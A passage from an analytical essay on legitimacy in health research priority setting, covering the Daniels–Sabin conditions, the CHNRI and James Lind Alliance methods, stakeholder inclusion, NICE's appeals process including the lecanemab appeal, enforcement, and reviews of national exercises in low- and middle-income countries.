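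A reason may also be relevant only because of how the organisers set up the exercise. CHNRI organisers have to tell scorers which population, diseases and places to consider, how soon they want results and how much risk to take. The five WHO exercises on child deaths used a United Nations target for 2015 as their deadline. All five largely favoured research on health policy and health systems, which would help countries make better use of existing treatments. Rudan finds this unsurprising given the urgency. A scientist working on a new vaccine might accept every score and still object that the deadline had ruled out her work in advance. The organisers therefore have to defend the deadline as well as the criteria.

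People who agree on which reasons are relevant may still weigh them differently. Suppose a funder can pay for a trial of cheaper cataract surgery or a trial of a new treatment for multiple sclerosis. Cataracts are much more common and the surgery works well, but multiple sclerosis is more severe. Two fair-minded people can agree that the number of patients, the severity of the disease and the chance of success matter, and that the neurologist's fame does not. They can still choose different trials without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

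The condition has still helped, because the two of them now know they disagree about how much severity should count. But it cannot settle who is right, and Badano (2017) objects in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism* that it leaves frequent conflicts of this kind to intuition.

### Facts, values and who can judge them

Some disagreements about a ranking are factual, such as whether a trial could recruit enough patients in five years. Others are about values, such as whether a gain in health matters more when it goes to a poor child. Separating the two is useful because the people best able to judge one may have no special ability to judge the other.

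Scientists are usually the best judges of which questions remain unanswered and how feasible they are to answer, and asking patients is usually the best way to find out what matters to them. Millum and colleagues report both points from the literature. They also found several authors who want stakeholders to choose the ranking criteria but give little argument for this.

Scientific training arguably does not teach anyone how to compare a child's interests with a pensioner's. A virologist may know more than anyone about a virus and still have thought no harder than her neighbours about who deserves help first. She is entitled to give her opinion on that question, but it should not be treated as a scientific finding.

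Hutton Ferris and Kniess are more sceptical about lay judgement and think that experts can have "normative expertise". They mention a public consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s over which procedures the state's Medicaid programme should cover. The citizens put vasectomies ahead of hip replacements, although a new hip can relieve severe pain and let someone walk again. This is a good warning, but it is not clear what went wrong. The participants may have had sound values but not known how much a hip replacement helps, which a doctor could have told them.

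Patients can know facts that experts don't, such as how clinic staff treat people with a stigmatised illness. Experts also tend to have similar educations and class backgrounds, so they can all overlook the same thing. Hutton Ferris and Kniess imagine citizens who insist that dialysis patients be able to travel to their appointments by limousine. Officials look into ordinary taxis as a compromise and discover that they are cheaper than the ambulances already in use. But Hutton Ferris and Kniess point out that nobody has shown that outsiders reliably improve decisions, and that officials could learn about patients' experiences through surveys and interviews.

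Even when organisers know whom to ask, their questions often mix facts and values. CHNRI's questions about answerability include whether a study would get ethical approval without major concerns, and answering this is partly a prediction of what a committee would decide and partly a moral judgement. A score for equity depends on who would receive a treatment, which an expert can estimate, and on which inequalities are unfair, which is a value judgement. An AI safety panel that scores topics for "importance" also mixes facts and values.

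Burden of disease can mislead in a similar way because it looks purely factual. Pratt and colleagues report that participants in a workshop on global health research preferred need as a criterion, and they argue that a high burden is not enough to show that research would meet a health need. In their view, what counts as a need depends partly on how one defines health. Organisers can separate the factual questions from the value judgements by asking experts to estimate who would benefit and by how much, and asking a wider group to judge how much those benefits matter.

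### How CHNRI divides the work

CHNRI is an attempt at this kind of division. Rudan developed the method in 2005 and 2006 with World Bank funding and advice from 26 experts. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* reports that more than 200 published studies have used it.

The experts who propose the research ideas also score them, and the merged list typically holds between 100 and 200. There are five standard criteria:

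- answerability, or whether research could answer the question;
- effectiveness, or whether the answer would lead to an intervention that works;
- deliverability, which includes whether people could afford the intervention and keep it going;
- the largest reduction in disease that it could achieve;
- its effect on equity.

An idea's overall score is the average across the criteria, which funders, patients or members of the public can weight.

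The two projects from the earlier example show how much can depend on the weights. The scores and weights are invented, and for simplicity there are only two criteria.

| Project | Answerability | Equity | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

As before, B comes first with equal weights. If the experts' scores stay the same but answerability gets a weight of 0.7 and equity 0.3, A totals (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75 and B totals (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.8) = 0.66, so A comes first.

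The order switches when the weight on answerability reaches four-sevenths, or about 0.57. Publishing this number would help a funder, because one that thinks equity deserves at least half the weight can choose B without settling on an exact weight.

Suppose the organisers now consult patients, who all want equal weights, and researchers, who all want 0.7 and 0.3. If they consult equal numbers of each and take the average, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and A wins by 0.70 to 0.68. If they consult twice as many patients as researchers, the weight on answerability falls to just under 0.57, and B wins by about 0.687 to 0.683. An organiser could therefore determine the winner by deciding how many people from each group to invite. A difference of 0.004 is far too small to justify funding one project over the other, and a panel that published only the ranking would also conceal how small the difference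 was.

Weighting lets the wider group influence the ranking, but its members cannot add an idea that the experts did not think of or correct a score that they know is wrong. If one idea scores higher than another on every criterion, no set of weights will reverse their order. The weighting is also optional, so an exercise can leave the wider group out.

Rudan calls the method democratic because each expert contributes equally to the result and no single person can dominate. That is a strength, but the organisers choose the experts, who score ideas that they and their colleagues proposed. Averaging the scores cancels out individual quirks, but not a preference that the whole profession shares.

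The number of experts also matters. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers. The first national exercise, in South Africa, had six experts score 63 ideas, and the WHO exercises on child deaths had between 13 and 45 experts. Most of these exercises were too small by this later standard, and a slightly different set of experts might have produced a noticeably different order. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because experts with the same training may make the same mistake.

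### How the James Lind Alliance divides it

In James Lind Alliance partnerships, patients, carers and clinicians make all the choices, including the ranking, whereas CHNRI consults such people only about weights. Companies may not take part, and researchers may do so only if they are also patients, carers or clinicians.

A steering group drawn from these three groups, with an adviser from the Alliance, begins by collecting "uncertainties" about treatment from surveys of patients, carers and clinicians, and from existing guidelines and reviews of the evidence. The organisers remove those that are out of scope, merge those that overlap and check whether research has already answered them. This usually leaves 60 to 70 questions. A second survey, in which the answers of patients and carers count as much as those of clinicians, reduces these to 20 to 30. Finally, at a workshop, 12 to 30 people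 discuss the questions in small groups and agree on a top ten.

Researchers are excluded from the meeting because patients and clinicians might otherwise not be heard. This leaves out the people who know most about research, but they still have plenty of influence because they write the proposals and review one another's work.

However, it leaves nobody in the workshop whose job is to judge whether a study could answer a question. The partnership checks the literature only to see whether an answer already exists. A top-ten question might be impossible to study with current methods, or might need a trial larger than any funder could afford. The Alliance partly avoids this problem by treating the top ten as important areas for research, not necessarily as exact questions. Researchers then have to turn each area into a study, which gives them back much of the control they had lost. Staley and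 Hanley found that British funders mostly went on to choose between proposals on scientific merit.

CHNRI relies on experts for value judgements that are not theirs to make, particularly when they score equity and draw up the list, while the Alliance relies on patients and clinicians to produce a list without a proper judgement of feasibility. A funder can make up for the Alliance's weakness more easily, because it can ask scientists which of ten questions are answerable but cannot recover the ideas that patients would have proposed if asked.

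CHNRI and the Alliance also differ in how participants exchange reasons. CHNRI experts answer separately, so nobody can intimidate or persuade them. People at an Alliance workshop can change one another's minds, but a confident consultant can also talk over a nervous patient. Workshop participants do give reasons, but outsiders benefit only if somebody writes them down.

### Do stakeholders have to be in the room?

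Daniels and Sabin do not require participation, so a panel of experts might conclude that it can work out for itself what fair-minded people would accept. One of the main disputes about the relevance condition is whether a panel can do this.

The wording of the relevance condition leaves some doubt about whose agreement is needed. In 2000 Daniels wrote that fair-minded people must agree that the reasons are relevant. In 2008 Daniels and Sabin wrote of reasons that "stakeholders can agree are relevant". The later version refers to real people with something at stake, but "can agree" does not mean that anyone has to ask them.

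Hutton Ferris and Kniess read Daniels as holding that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for legitimacy. Unelected members of the public can still help indirectly, by raising reasons that the panel would have missed and making its work more visible. If that is all they do, a panel should invite them only when the benefit is worth the cost. Hutton Ferris and Kniess give a cost of £30,000 to £100,000 for one kind of citizens' meeting, in which 10 to 25 people deliberate over several weekends. They add that each new participant is likely to contribute less than the last, and that at some point the panel will have heard enough.

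Other writers interpret relevance more strictly. *What do District Health Planners in Tanzania think about improving priority setting* argues that only "participation by the full range of stakeholders" can ensure that a panel considers the full range of relevant reasons. Bruni and colleagues likewise judged that Ontario's strategy only partly met the relevance condition, because no members of the public had helped set priorities.

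The strict interpretation is too strong. No exercise can include everyone with an interest, especially when the people who would benefit from the research may not have been born yet. A panel might also think of every relevant reason without consulting anyone, but it would have no way of knowing that it had. People who believe they already understand what patients care about are unlikely to notice when they are wrong, so a panel that consults nobody will find it hard to show that it has met the condition.

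Including people in a decision does not give them a say if they are afraid to speak. Gibson, Martin and Singer (2005), in *Priority setting in hospitals*, studied the planning process at a Toronto hospital. Executives had designed the process to include a broad range of senior and middle-level clinical and administrative leaders, but three differences in power still limited how inclusive it was. Gibson and colleagues therefore proposed a fifth condition, the "empowerment condition", which says that decision makers should try to minimise differences in power and give people effective opportunities to participate.

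The participants in this case were all leaders in the same hospital. If differences in rank can limit what a middle manager contributes, they presumably limit a patient who has never attended such a meeting much more. *Challenges to fair decision-making processes in the context of health care services*, a study in Tanzania, explains that prejudice can lower people's self-worth, which makes them less willing to speak. It recommends training and orientation for participants, and respect for one another's opinions.

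The empowerment condition makes sense for any process that includes stakeholders. Whether it belongs in the standard itself is less clear, because Daniels and Sabin do not require stakeholders to be included. A panel made up entirely of confident experts would easily satisfy the condition, so it is of little use to outsiders unless it comes with a duty to include them.

Bridget Pratt, a research ethicist, and her colleagues go further and argue for "deep inclusion". Millum and colleagues describe its three dimensions:

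- Breadth covers which groups take part and how many people come from each.
- Qualitative equality means that powerful participants have no more influence than others.
- High-quality participation by people outside the elite means that they share in decisions throughout, instead of commenting on someone else's draft.

Pratt, in *Constructing citizen engagement in health research priority-setting*, warns that engagement without attention to power can produce "presence without voice and voice without influence". Whoever starts the exercise has much of the power, because they usually decide whom to invite and how to frame the discussion. If they present the topic as how individuals can live more healthily, nobody may propose a study of bad housing. Pratt also advises against pairing individual patients with representatives of doctors' organisations, because the representatives are more used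 to policy discussions. The number of lay members matters for the same reason, which may be why the only one on Singer's cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee.

Practice falls well short of this demanding ideal. In *Achieving inclusive research priority-setting*, Pratt (2021) reports that researchers seldom treat patients and the public as full partners, especially when setting priorities.

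Handing the process to a community organisation does not guarantee deep inclusion either. *How is inclusiveness in health systems research priority-setting affected* (Pratt, Srinivas and Seshadri, 2022) examines a project in Karnataka, India. An organisation representing the Soliga, an indigenous people, led a process to choose research that would improve women's use of maternal and child health services. The organisation's leaders came from every part of the district and would discuss even a single dissenting opinion. But only five of its 21 district leaders were women. One female leader said that women had families to look after and could not easily travel to meetings. The poorest Soliga did not become leaders because they lived on daily wages and the work was unpaid. A small travel allowance might have changed who set the priorities.

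The evidence from this case is limited. The researchers interviewed only four women, compared with eleven men. Most of the community members interviewed had ties to the organisation, and two of the three authors had run the project with it. Still, these insiders had no obvious reason to exaggerate the absence of women.

Pratt and colleagues count people as "heard" only if their ideas appear in the final result. That standard is too strict, since a panel may have good reasons to reject an idea, and those who proposed it may even agree once they know the reasons. It would be better to require organisers to answer each proposal. If the panel leaves out a topic that a patient proposed, the organisers should publish the reason, so that she can tell whether the panel considered her proposal and what she would have to show to change its decision.

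## Correcting decisions: the revision, appeals and enforcement conditions in practice

A patient who learns why a panel dropped her topic may have a good argument against the decision. The revision and appeals condition requires someone to consider her argument, and the enforcement condition requires someone to check that this happened. Organisers may find these two conditions more burdensome than the publicity condition, because they have to reopen a ranking they thought they had finished.

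### Settling disputes and keeping up with the evidence

The revision and appeals condition is meant to settle disputes over particular decisions and to improve policies as the evidence changes. *Improving district level health planning and priority setting in Tanzania* describes both purposes.

Correcting a mistake and responding to new evidence need different arrangements. Suppose a panel ranks a vaccine trial low in March because no candidate vaccine looks safe. If the panel overlooked a published study of a safe candidate, the trial's supporters have a grievance and should be able to appeal. If the study comes out in September, the panel made no mistake, and the supporters only need it to reconsider the ranking.

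An organisation can allow appeals but have no procedure for revising its older decisions. *Public legitimacy of healthcare resource allocation committees* assesses the committee that recommends which new treatments Israel should cover. By 2019 stakeholders could appeal against a treatment's place in the committee's ranking, though not against its final recommendations. But the committee had no procedure for removing a treatment that the country already covered.

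*Integrating health technology assessment and the right to health* objects to treating appeals and revision as a single condition. Doing so implies that revision must wait for an appeal, which makes complainants responsible for starting it. In the South African case *Mazibuko*, by contrast, the court treated revising policy as part of the government's constitutional duty. The objection is especially strong for research, because the future patients who have most to lose will never complain.

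A research funder should therefore set its own dates for reopening decisions and specify what would justify reopening one early. *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness*, which reports advice from panellists on coverage decisions, recommends defining "new evidence" in advance. A funder's definition might include a failed replication of the study that made a topic look promising.

### What does not count as an appeal

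*Designing and Implementing Deliberative Processes for Health Technology Assessment* defines an appeal as a process in which stakeholders apply to have a recommendation revised, offer arguments and receive a reasoned response. Organisers sometimes offer something else in place of an appeal and assume that it is sufficient.

A comment period takes few resources to run and can prevent many appeals. But it comes before the decision, so people cannot object to the reasons given for it, and the organisers may not answer their comments.

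An erratum corrects a plain mistake, such as a wrong total. Anyone should be able to request one, and checking the mistake does not require a panel.

Repeating the exercise produces a new ranking and can take account of new evidence, but a person who complained about the old ranking still does not learn whether she was right. If the panel is small, her topic may also rise or fall just because different experts replied.

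### How NICE hears appeals

NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments to pay for, keeps appeals separate from consultation on draft guidance and from the correction of minor factual errors, which its staff handle. Anyone with new data has to ask for a review instead of appealing. Appeals come after a committee has finished its "final draft guidance" but before NICE publishes the final version.

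Anyone designing an appeals process has to decide who may appeal, on what grounds, to whom and by when, and what an appeal can change. NICE's *Guide to the technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeal process* (2023) covers these questions in detail.

Only "consultees" may appeal. These include the company that makes the treatment, national patient groups, professional bodies and the experts who took part in the appraisal. Nobody can become a consultee once the final draft is out, so a patient who first hears of the decision on the news has to persuade a consultee group to appeal for her.

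Consultees can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers, or made a recommendation that is unreasonable given the evidence. NICE interprets these grounds narrowly. "Unfairly" refers only to the process, so a consultee cannot argue that refusing a treatment is unfair to patients. A recommendation counts as unreasonable only if it is "obviously and unarguably wrong", is illogical, or does not add up.

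One of NICE's non-executive directors first removes any points that fall outside the grounds for appeal or are not arguable, after giving reasons and letting the appellant respond. A panel of five then hears the rest. Four of the five are independent of NICE, and none of them helped to write the guidance. The panel must include a lay representative, and the public can watch the hearings.

The deadline for an appeal is 15 working days after NICE sends out the final draft. According to NICE's *Making an appeal*, a consultee who wants to challenge a favourable recommendation must also give notice within the first five of those days. NICE added this rule in 2025 so that patients could get recommended treatments two weeks sooner when nobody objected. *Changes to appeal period for technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* reports that six of the eleven organisations that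 responded to NICE's consultation supported the change, but three of the four patient groups opposed it.

The panel can dismiss the appeal, ask for minor changes or send the guidance back to the committee, but it cannot substitute its own recommendation. NICE publishes the appeal letters, along with the panel's decision and reasons.

Between March 2019 and March 2024, NICE published 416 pieces of guidance and received appeals against 30 drafts, about 7 percent. NICE had not recommended the treatment in 23 of those drafts.

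### An appeal over an Alzheimer's drug

NICE had rejected lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, and in January 2026 a panel heard an appeal from its maker, Eisai. Eisai and NHS England had disagreed about what each infusion of the drug would cost, and Eisai had asked more than once how NHS England had reached its figure. NICE's *Advice on lecanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia* records that the explanation arrived four working days before the committee's third meeting. The committee had been undecided between the two estimates, and at that meeting it accepted NHS England's.

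NICE's staff told the panel that the drug would not have been cost-effective on either estimate, and that NICE could not compel NHS England to send the information sooner. The panel upheld the complaint anyway, because the figures were important and Eisai had not had enough time to examine them. Eisai had since found errors in the figures.

But the panel dismissed the complaint about the cost of a genetic test, which NHS England put at £250 and Eisai at £41.10. It did so because the test had very little effect on the drug's cost-effectiveness, and the committee could not investigate every discrepancy.

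Eisai also won on how the committee had measured the effects on carers. Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* explains that the complaint concerned a standard questionnaire that greatly underestimated the disease's impact on them. The panel sent the case back to the committee to reconsider this and to give stakeholders time to respond on infusion costs. *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs* (Marshall, 2026) reports that by late July NICE's committees had met for a fourth time to discuss lecanemab and a similar drug, and that both manufacturers were in talks with NICE.

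Eisai won the right to a proper hearing, with no guarantee of a different decision. This is what Daniels and Sabin would want from an appeal, since a company or patient who then loses has less reason to think the committee ignored them. But the case took at least six months, and a company with a lawyer and a professor at the hearing was much better placed to fight it than a small patient group would have been.

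### Appealing against a research ranking

Organisers of a research ranking can copy NICE's independent panel and published decisions, but not its grounds for appeal. Experts' scores for research topics are largely guesses, and hardly any are "obviously and unarguably wrong". NICE can also refuse new evidence at an appeal because consultees have already had a chance to submit it, but organisers who never consulted outsiders don't have that justification. A better ground for appeal would be that the organisers overlooked a relevant reason or failed to answer it.

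Restricting appeals to those who took part also makes little sense, since a researcher whose topic was left off the list may not have known about the exercise. The organisers can let anyone appeal, then reject weak appeals quickly with a sentence or two of explanation.

The best time for appeals is after the organisers publish a provisional ranking and before a funder commits money. Israel's committee hears appeals at about this point, between the two phases of its deliberations. Supporters of topics that an appeal might displace also need a chance to respond.

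The right remedy depends on the complaint.

A researcher who thinks the exercise omitted a topic should show that the topic is within scope and that no topic on the list already covers it. If she is right, the organisers can ask the original experts to score it. They should include a few topics that the experts have already scored, to check that the experts are being about as generous as before. If it is too late for that, the organisers can publish the omission beside the ranking and tell any funder that uses the ranking.

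A miscounted score calls for an erratum, but the error can matter a great deal. Suppose six of ten experts answer "yes" to a CHNRI question, one answers "no" and three leave it blank. The correct score is 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86. If a spreadsheet treats the blanks as "no", the score falls to 0.60. The organisers should recalculate every topic, since the same mistake has probably affected others, and publish the old and new rankings together.

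Someone might object that the chance of publication in a famous journal is not a relevant reason to fund research. The organisers can recalculate the ranking without that criterion. If the top five stay the same, they can say so and drop the criterion next time. A complaint that equity should have counted for more is harder to resolve, because an appeal panel has no better claim to know the right weight than the original panel. The appeal panel can still require the organisers to show how the ranking changes with the weight given to equity. *Moving Towards Accountability for Reasonableness* also suggests minority reports, in which outvoted members explain their disagreement.

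An applicant whose grant proposal is rejected should direct any appeal to the funder. She has a good case if a reviewer had a conflict of interest, misread her proposal or used a criterion that the funder had not announced. Thinking that the reviewers undervalued her idea is not enough, because then every rejected applicant could appeal. If she wins, new reviewers should assess the proposal. The funder will need to hold some money back or promise her a place in the next round, because the budget may be spent before she wins.

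Grant appeals mostly protect researchers. A patient group is more likely to complain that a funder named its disease as a priority and then funded no research on it. Few applicants would have reason to raise this, so funders should accept such complaints from people who never applied for a grant.

### Finding the people a decision may harm

Appeals help only those who know that a decision has affected them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Legitimate Priority Setting*, Jansen, Baltussen and Bærøe (2018) therefore start well before the appeals stage. They argue that health authorities must treat everyone as a moral equal and owe a particular duty to people whom a decision disadvantages.

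They describe four ways a decision may harm someone. A patient may lose out directly, because the authority refuses a treatment, or indirectly, because a newly approved treatment displaces the one she needs. A clinician may have to tell patients about a refusal, which can damage the clinician's relationship with them. Someone else may have to carry out a decision they strongly disagree with.

Jansen and colleagues turn this into a checklist of 29 questions in five steps. The table gives them in shortened form.

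| Step | Questions |
|---|---|
| Identify those at risk of harm (4) | Who may lose health if the decision is negative? Who may lose health if it is positive? Who has to communicate it? Who has to implement it? |
| Include them (8) | Do all relevant stakeholders know that they can take part, and how? Is taking part practical? Have the organisers tried to include people who are hard to reach? Can stakeholders help to choose topics? Can they help to define the questions? Can they help to develop recommendations? Can they help to evaluate decisions? Is there another way to learn the values of those who do not take part? |
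| Make participation meaningful (9) | Do stakeholders receive the evidence in full and on time? Can they understand it? Can they speak freely? Do others treat their views with respect? Do they have enough time? Do their views count equally? Do they know how the organisers will use their input? Can they actively join in the discussion? Will the organisers consider gathering more evidence? |
| Communicate the result (4) | Do the organisers explain their reasoning and process? Do they record and answer stakeholders' input? Is the result clear? Do stakeholders hear about it in time? |
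| Allow appeals and evaluation (4) | Can stakeholders easily appeal against the reasoning or the process? Can the public read the appeals? Do the organisers handle appeals consistently and explain the outcomes clearly? Can an appeal change the decision or the process? |

The questions about harm also apply well to research. The people at risk include patients whose disease falls below the cut-off and those whose existing research programme would lose money to a new priority. A grants officer may have to turn down good applicants because of a ranking she did not help make. Future patients cannot attend a meeting, but the organisers can ask someone to argue for them.

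In a ranking, however, moving one topic up almost always harms the supporters of another, so special concern for those who may be harmed does not help the organisers decide whom to favour. It is more useful as a reminder to look for people who would otherwise stay silent, unlike rejected researchers, who will usually speak for themselves.

Jansen and colleagues developed the questions by reflecting on the Daniels–Sabin standard and related literature, and they offer them as a starting point. They say there is no decisive evidence about the right answers. The checklist also lacks questions about enforcement and about whether the people who hear an appeal are independent of those who made the decision. An organisation could therefore answer "yes" to all the questions about appeals while judging every appeal itself.

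### Who can enforce the process

The weakest form of enforcement is a voluntary commitment. *A qualitative evaluation of priority-setting by the Health Benefits Package Advisory Panel* describes a Kenyan panel that worked from its own procedures manual, which covered meetings, communication and conflicts of interest. According to the study, the manual was a good way of keeping the panel to its principles. But it did not bind senior politicians, who did not adopt the panel's proposals. One panel member said "there was nothing to appeal". An expert panel that advises a foundation could easily end up in the same position.

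A contract can bind both the foundation that commissions a ranking and the panel that produces it. The foundation could withhold the final payment until the panel has published its scores and answered every appeal. In return, the foundation could promise to explain any departure from the ranking. But outsiders usually cannot enforce a contract between two other parties, so a rejected researcher has no remedy if the foundation and the panel both choose to ignore her appeal.

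A right to appeal is stronger when it is set in statute. The British regulation headed *NICE recommendations* gives "a person aggrieved by a recommendation" a right to appeal on the same grounds that NICE uses, so NICE cannot stop hearing appeals when they become inconvenient. An appellant who loses can also ask the High Court for permission to seek a judicial review. NICE still controls many of the details, such as the five-day deadline for giving notice. Legislation would be excessive for most research rankings, but it may suit a public agency with a large research budget.

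Research also has gatekeepers who can stop or delay a study, and Dupras and colleagues would use them to enforce the standard in genomics. They found that 31 of 45 genetics studies gave no reason for leaving out minority data. They want researchers to justify such exclusions to the funder, the ethics board, the committee that controls access to the data, and the journal.

The reasons given in the other 14 studies varied in quality. Some researchers worried that differences between groups would distort the results, or that the minority samples were too small to show anything reliable, and these could well be relevant reasons. Others mentioned the time that extra analyses would take, or feared that mixed data would slow peer review. A member of an excluded group has little reason to accept the worry about peer review, which is mainly about the researchers' convenience.

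Under the proposal, reviewers who found a justification weak would normally ask the researchers to "reconsider pending revisions" rather than reject the study. At each stage, the researchers could either change the study or argue that the request was mistaken. Dupras and colleagues also recommend telling researchers about the requirements well in advance. Each field could keep a list of acceptable and unacceptable reasons, so that reviewers do not invent their own.

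The proposal is sensible because it uses existing checks, but it is still only a proposal. Journals had published all 31 studies that gave no reason, so gatekeepers are not much help until someone tells them what to look for. Reviewers from the same field may also see nothing odd in a habit they share. Dupras and colleagues partly address this by proposing that groups at risk of exclusion also take part in enforcement.

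Gatekeepers have less control over rankings than over studies. Ethics boards and data committees see a study only after someone has chosen its topic. A journal could refuse to publish a ranking that omits its full list of topics and scores, and a funder could refuse to rely on it. But an author can post a ranking online without anyone's permission, and a foundation that spends its own endowment doesn't depend on another funder. For such a foundation, the realistic options are a public commitment and an outside auditor who can publish the findings.

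### Signs that the safeguards are not working

An organisation can have an appeals policy and an enforcer on paper and still fail both conditions. An assessor should look for these signs:

- **The original panel hears the appeals.** Israel's committee does this. Its members know the case well, but they have to admit their own mistake to uphold an appeal. A small organisation that cannot afford a separate panel can ask one or two outsiders to decide.
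- **The deadline comes too early.** People cannot appeal properly if the organisers publish their reasons after the deadline or just before it.
- **The money has already gone.** An appeal that comes after the funder has committed its whole budget can produce an apology but not a grant.
- **Successful appeals never change a decision.** Some should lead only to a clearer explanation, but if all of them do, the panel may be protecting the ranking.
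- **Nobody appeals.** People may be satisfied, or they may not know that they can. NICE's figures suggest that appeals can be uncommon even when the process works, so the assessor should ask a few of those who lost out whether they knew about it.
- **The enforcer has no sanction.** An advisory board that can only write private letters to a foundation's director is easy to ignore. It has more power if it can publish its criticisms or hold up a payment, and less if the director can dismiss its members.

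## How health bodies have fared against the conditions

Most of the health bodies that researchers have checked against the Daniels–Sabin standard had no appeals process. They usually did better at publishing their decisions and basing them on evidence. Researchers have learned this mainly from official documents and interviews with the people in charge. They can use such sources to identify which conditions organisations neglect, but can learn little from them about whether the people who lost out accepted the result.

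### Nine attempts to set national research priorities

Tomlinson, Chopra and colleagues (2011), in *A review of selected research priority setting processes at national level*, examined how low- and middle-income countries had chosen their priorities for health research. They gathered presentations from a WHO workshop held in Geneva in 2008, asked the presenters for more information, and searched for articles published since 2000. The search added little, since 67 of the 83 articles were irrelevant. They ended up with nine exercises in eight countries, which they judged by four criteria:

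- documentation and legitimacy, or whether the organisers recorded how they decided, publicised their decisions and reasons, and used the best information available;
- stakeholder involvement, or whether the widest possible range of people took part;
- revision and appeals, or whether people could get decisions changed and disputes settled;
- leadership, or whether leaders took responsibility for the other three and for monitoring and improving the process.

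These are close to the four conditions, except that Tomlinson and colleagues asked who took part instead of whether the reasons were relevant.

Most of the countries used a published method. The Combined Approach Matrix arranges the evidence about a disease or risk factor in a grid. The Council on Health Research for Development (COHRED) gives guidance on who should take part and how to choose criteria. An international commission promoted the Essential National Health Research approach in 1990.

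| Exercise | Method | Led by | Documentation | Stakeholder involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Combined Approach Matrix and a search for gaps in information | Health ministry | Good, with a dedicated website | Many experts and managers, but little public involvement |
| Brazil | COHRED | Health ministry | Good, with five documented steps | Extensive, with public consultation |
| South Africa (1) | Essential National Health Research, with a Delphi panel | One government department | Covered 12 sectors | Some |
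| South Africa (2) | CHNRI | Researchers | Individual experts' scores available | Medium-sized group of professionals and members of the public |
| Philippines | COHRED | Health department and research council | Regional, zonal and national consultations | Poor, and some participants thought the process irrelevant |
| Peru | COHRED | A hired researcher | Two reports, discussed at a workshop | Limited |
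| Cameroon | Essential National Health Research | One government department | Poor, with no account of the process | Very limited |
| Pakistan | Combined Approach Matrix | Health ministry | Began with a national seminar | None |
| Argentina | Combined Approach Matrix | Researchers, with government support | Poor and hard for the public to obtain | None |

The table omits appeals because none of the nine exercises had a working appeals process. Cameroon had listed one among its objectives but had no plan for creating it.

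Malaysia and Brazil did best. Malaysia's website explained how the organisers had chosen stakeholders and gave the timetable. Malaysia was also the only country to have repeated its exercise, so it could at least revise old priorities. Brazil did more to involve the public. *Research for better health* (Romero and Quental, 2014) describes how 510 professionals wrote a first draft, which the health ministry put online for 45 days of public comment. Local, state and national conferences then discussed it, ending with a meeting of 431 delegates in 2004.

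Tomlinson and colleagues suggest that senior leadership helped the two countries that did best, since the health ministry ran the exercise in both. But Pakistan's health ministry also ran its exercise, which did badly. Tomlinson and colleagues concluded that no country met the revision or enforcement conditions, even where a ministry led the exercise.

The priorities were often too vague to challenge. Outside South Africa, they were broad categories of disease instead of specific research questions. If the published priority is "communicable diseases", someone who wants a trial of a cheaper malaria drug cannot easily tell whether the decision went against her.

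The finding about appeals is probably reliable, since a country with a working appeals process would have had good reason to mention it in Geneva. The ratings for stakeholder involvement are less reliable. Pakistan's seminar included people from ministries, universities, companies and charities, yet Tomlinson and colleagues recorded no stakeholder involvement. Three of the four reviewers had co-written the report of South Africa's CHNRI exercise, so their praise for its specific questions deserves some caution, although they also faulted it on appeals.

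### Panama's three exercises

Romero and Quental applied the four conditions to three priority-setting exercises held in Panama between 2006 and 2011. They worked from official documents. Romero had earlier sat on a directors' committee at the government science agency responsible for the exercises.

For the 2006 science plan, six researchers chose the health priorities without consulting other scientists or the public. Five of the six came from the Gorgas Institute, which received 38 percent of the agency's spending on health research projects between 2004 and 2012. Romero and Quental do not accuse anyone of favouritism, but scientists at other institutions might well have wanted to ask whether there was any.

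An outside review of the plan recommended a more systematic exercise, so in 2007 the agency held a workshop for 65 people. They scored health problems on four criteria, then ranked them using the formula (magnitude + severity) × cost-efficiency × feasibility. The health ministry had 25 of the 65 places. The social security fund, which provides health care for over 60 percent of Panamanians, had one, and the national cancer hospital had none. Neither the agency nor the ministry adopted the results at the time.

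For the 2010 plan, a 13-person commission met in private and added the workshop's priorities to its own long list. When Romero and Quental wrote, the government had suspended research funding for two years, so even a perfect list would have had little effect.

Romero and Quental judged that all three exercises met the relevance condition and none met the publicity or enforcement conditions. The 2006 plan met the revision condition because outsiders reviewed it, and the 2010 plan partly met it. But they counted an exercise as meeting the relevance condition if the participants had looked at health data and used criteria. That test is too easy, because six researchers can study the data carefully and still favour their own institute's work. For publicity, they required public discussion before the government approved the plan, which Daniels and Sabin do not demand. Under Daniels and Sabin's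 definition, the 2010 plan might partly have met the condition, since anyone could read it on the agency's website. Researchers apply the same four labels to different tests, so an assessor should not simply add up the passes and failures from different studies.

### Later reviews of research priorities

*How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) reviewed 91 priority-setting exercises, about half of them global. Researchers took part in all of them, but patients or other community members took part in only 29 percent. Sixty-seven percent used explicit criteria, and only 22 percent showed any evidence of putting the priorities into practice or following them up.

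McGregor and colleagues did not check for appeals. They also relied on published reports in English, so some organisers may have followed up their priorities without writing about it. Even so, organisers appear to have put much more work into choosing priorities than into what happened afterwards.

Zambia had held up to six health research priority-setting exercises by 2018. *Evaluating health research priority-setting in low-income countries* (Kapiriri, Schuster-Wallace and Chanda-Kapata, 2018) assessed the process through 28 interviews, mostly with officials and academics. The interviewees described it as participatory but said it lacked community involvement, appeals and a strategy for telling people the results. They also said that funders largely determined what research took place. Zambia's 2018 exercise, held after the interviews, produced nearly 300 priorities, including 66 for malaria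 and 60 for HIV, which is so many that funders still have to do most of the choosing.

There has been little sign of improvement since. *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, published in 2025, reports that organisers still struggle to get priorities revised and to track whether those priorities change what gets funded.

### A Ugandan hospital

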